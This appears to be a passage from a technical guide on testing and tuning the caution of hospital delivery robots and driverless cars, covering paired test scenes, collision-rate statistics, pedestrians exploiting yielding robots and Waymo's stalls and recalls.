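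The robot should then meet people it has little or no chance of hitting, because they are seated, walking away or behind glass. The person behind glass is the most informative test, because a collision is impossible and even an enormous penalty should not stop a robot that judges the risk correctly. The engineer has to confirm that the robot detects the glass, since a laser scanner's beam may pass straight through it. A seated visitor is a weaker test, because visitors sometimes stand up, and a very high penalty can make a robot wait even if it correctly judges that risk to be small.

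Some tests should require the robot to approach a place where a person might be. For example, it might have to drive up to a reception desk, once with a clerk behind it and once with no one there. If the robot reaches the empty desk but stays away when the clerk is there, it has probably learned to avoid people too broadly, because the clerk is no more likely to collide with it than a person behind glass. A robot arm's refusal to hand someone an object is weaker evidence of overcaution. The arm may have estimated the small collision risk correctly but been trained with a penalty large enough to make refusal the better choice, or its training may have counted any touch as a collision.

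Paired scenes can then vary the danger. In one, a nurse walks across the robot's path. In the other, the nurse starts from the same place at the same speed but walks away from that path. If the robot drives on in 95% of the harmless scenes and 10% of the dangerous ones, it can tell them apart, and any remaining overcaution comes from how it weighs smaller risks. If it drives on in only 15% of the harmless scenes and 10% of the dangerous ones, it treats nearly every nurse as dangerous. Having the nurse cross farther and farther ahead of the robot shows how small the risk must become before it will go.

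In simulation, the engineer can also measure the risk that the robot declined to take. The engineer saves the simulation's state when the robot stops, then has a competent planner attempt the crossing from that state 1,000 times, with different human movements each time. If the planner collides 20 times, the risk was about 2%. If the designer considers that risk acceptable, a robot that also estimated 2% and still stopped has a problem with its penalty. A robot that estimated 40% has a wrong forecast or an aversion. This comparison is easiest when a separate critic estimates the chance of a collision, because an ordinary value network mixes that chance with the expected reward.

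The last step is to train the robot at several penalties or cost limits and plot completed trips against collisions. If a lower penalty adds many completed trips and few collisions, the old one was too high. Loosening the limit gained little in Yao and colleagues' sweep, where going from 0.8 to 1.2 saved 0.6 seconds per trip and raised the collision rate from 5.44% to 6.24%. A better forecast should give more completed trips at every collision rate. Running the paired scenes at each setting shows whether a lower penalty makes the robot less cautious only where the risk is small or around everyone.

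| Test | Penalty too high | Wrong forecast of people | Over-generalized avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same route, nobody there | Drives normally | Drives normally | Drives normally |
| Person behind glass | Passes | Passes, unless the forecast ignores the glass | Stops or takes a detour |
| Desk with a clerk behind it | Approaches | Approaches | Stays away |
| Nurse crossing farther and farther ahead | Goes only when the risk is tiny | Misjudges particular kinds of movement | Hardly responds to the distance |
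| Estimated and measured risk | Agree | Estimate too high when people would make room | Estimate too high even for harmless people |
| Lower penalty | Many more trips, few more collisions | More trips, but also more collisions when the forecast is right | Bolder around everyone at once |
| Repair | Lower the penalty or set a cost limit | Use joint prediction, or train among people who react more realistically | Add harmless encounters and inputs that identify them |

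A robot can have two faults at once, so its results will not always fit one column. For example, a high penalty can hide bad predictions, because a robot that refuses every crossing never acts on them. The engineer should therefore fix one fault at a time and repeat the tests after each fix.

### How many clean runs are enough

Lowering a penalty should wait for evidence that the robot is safe, and a few clean runs provide very little. If the chance of a collision is p per run, the chance of n runs in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

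p = 3/n.

After 300 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no collisions, or about 4,700 with one. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no collisions. Similarly, π₀ completed no dangerous handovers in 100 trials on the physical arm, but the true rate could still have been 3%.

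The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which they rarely are. Jafari and colleagues recorded 320 passes in a hallway without a collision, which would put the upper limit on the collision rate at 0.9%. But those passes were split evenly between two controllers, so the limit for each is 1.9%. The same 32 volunteers also walked past the robot five times in a row with each controller. If each volunteer behaved the same way every time, there were only 32 independent tests per controller, and the limit rises to about 9%.

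The test runs must also include close passes with people. An overcautious robot that waits for the corridor to empty can complete 300 deliveries and pass close to someone on only 30 of them. Even if it never hits anyone, its collision rate could still be about 10% per close pass. The engineer should therefore count close passes as well as trips.

A hospital has to test the policy it will install, and test again after any retraining, because policies trained in the same way may behave very differently. CrowdNav++, another learned planner in Yao and colleagues' benchmark, succeeded in 81.84% of runs among people walking in groups, but the standard deviation between training runs was more than 15 percentage points.

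Overcaution is much easier to measure than danger. An engineer needs about 200 runs of each version of the robot to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the timeout rate from 20% to 10%, but about 23,000 runs of each to have the same chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A team that makes its delivery robot less cautious will see faster deliveries within days, but could miss a doubling of the collision rate for months.

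### People who notice that the robot gives way

Simulated pedestrians do not get annoyed or learn that a robot always stops, so the later tests need real people. Volunteers in Jafari and colleagues' hallway study preferred a steady, operator-driven robot to a slower automatic one. Even at 2.8 metres per second, they gave the operator-driven robot a median comfort rating of 4 out of 5, one point more than they gave the standard social force controller, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

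Jafari and colleagues kept the operator's speed constant partly because comfort ratings varied more in slow encounters, where people interpreted the robot's behaviour differently. None of their four conditions tested deliberate hesitation, so the study is better evidence for smooth movement than for assertiveness. A hospital could compare hesitant and assertive robots directly by varying how long the robot pauses while keeping its speed and passing distance the same.

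Some people take advantage of a robot that gives way. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children’s Abuse of Social Robots*, observed children in a shopping mall who persistently obstructed a robot. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the remotely operated robot asked anyone in its way to step aside, and if they did not, it turned and went the other way. Some children went on to hit and kick it, mainly when they were in groups with no adults nearby.

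The robot gave way because of a fixed rule, so the study shows how people may respond to such behaviour but not how a robot might learn it. The study also did not compare it with a robot that held its ground, which children might have blocked too. In interviews for a related study, 74% of the children described the robot as human-like, and half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it, so the robot's timidity is only one possible reason children were drawn to block it.

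Brščić and colleagues tried to reduce abuse of the robot by programming it to be more avoidant. It estimated the chance of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, it headed for a busier place or a taller person. This reduced abuse in the mall, but height is a crude input, and a rule like this could also make a robot leave a polite child or an adult in a wheelchair. Over-generalized avoidance can therefore come from hand-written rules as well as from training.

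Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, makes a similar argument about cars, using the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield first. Pedestrians usually wait for cars, even at crossings where they have the right of way, because they would suffer far more in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. If a pedestrian gains B by crossing at once and loses H if the car hits them, crossing is worthwhile when the chance that the car fails to stop is below

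B/(B + H).

The robot's break-even rule also applies to a pedestrian deciding whether to cross. If being hit is 100,000 times as bad as waiting, the pedestrian should wait for a driver who fails to stop once in 1,000 times, but has no such reason to wait for a car that is certain to stop. Millard-Ball concludes that people will be able to step in front of driverless cars with impunity. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of the argument, this could encourage neighbourhoods built around walking, but also slow the cars enough to hamper their adoption.

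The conclusion holds only if the car has enough distance to brake, as Millard-Ball adds in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. People must also be able to tell which cars are driverless, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*. While driverless and human-driven cars share the road, someone who is unsure which kind is coming should still wait.

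People have little reason to wait for a light delivery robot, even if it sometimes fails to stop, because being hit by one is usually much less serious than being hit by a heavier vehicle. Clear signals and steady movement can help it get through, since most people make room when they understand where something is going.

### Driverless cars that stalled or became bolder

The driverless taxi company Waymo has had trouble with cars that yielded too readily. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo product manager Chris Ludwick says that overly passive cars become disruptive. The company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which Ludwick calls necessary for expanding in busy San Francisco.

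The change had drawbacks for other people on the road. One pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he was past the front of it at a crossing. This surprised him, though the car did not hit him and a human driver might have done the same. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. These reports show that a company can make its cars less timid through software updates, but they are weak evidence about collision penalties because they do not show whether Waymo changed a learned policy, a hand-written rule or both.

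The best-documented stall had a different cause. Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025) reports that a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and added to the gridlock. O'Kane (2025), in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout*, explains that the cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, which should have let them carry on. But many asked the company's staff to confirm that this was right.

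Waymo's cars could handle junctions with dead traffic signals. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), they got through about 7,000 on the day of the power failure, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that the replies came late. Suppose 20 staff can each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but at 60 the queue grows by 40 every minute. A precaution that works for one car can therefore stop a fleet when every car needs it at once.

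A learned model may have decided when the cars asked, but the company designed the procedure that required them to wait for an answer. Retraining the cars with a smaller collision penalty would not have shortened the queue. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park as the blackout continued, and later promised an update to take cars through such junctions "more decisively".

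Other stalls are harder to explain. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction before calling the police. From behind, a lost connection would look the same as excessive caution. Delivery robots in English towns have also braked for no visible reason. In both cases, an observer would need the operators' logs to identify the cause.

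Driverless cars have also been too bold. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. The company then recalled its fleet for a software update because the cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where someone was directing traffic by hand. These are faults in understanding instructions and may have nothing to do with the assertive driving style. But they show that one fleet can be too timid in some situations and too bold in others, so a single caution setting cannot fix both problems.

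### Extra caution in early deployment

A new robot should probably start out more cautious than its designer eventually wants it to be, because an injury may be permanent, while a late delivery is easy to make up for. The designer also knows least about the collision rate at the beginning. It may take thousands of encounters to discover that a robot is not cautious enough, whereas too much caution shows up within a few hundred runs and is usually easier to correct.

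The strongest objection is that stopping is not always safe. A parked robot can block a corridor during an emergency, and people may learn to walk in front of a robot that always yields. Extra caution also makes it slower to collect evidence, because a robot that avoids people has few encounters that show how it behaves near them. These are good reasons to make the robot cautious mainly by having it move slowly. A slow robot that keeps moving gathers experience near people, and any contact is likely to be gentler.

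The hospital can decide in advance when to relax the limits. Suppose it requires strong evidence that the robot accidentally touches someone in fewer than one in 1,000 close encounters. That takes about 3,000 encounters without an accidental touch, or 75 days for one robot with 40 encounters a day. Ten identical robots could reach that number in about eight days, but such a short period may not include the busiest shift changes or a crowded visiting day. The hospital could then raise the speed limit slightly on one ward and start counting again. In the meantime, it could log what a less cautious policy would have done each time the robot stopped and test those decisions in simulation.

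Emergencies are too rare to test for on ordinary working days, so the hospital has to stage them. After the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that driverless cars will cope with an earthquake. A hospital could hold a fire drill with every robot running, cut the wireless network partway through, and check that none stops in a doorway.
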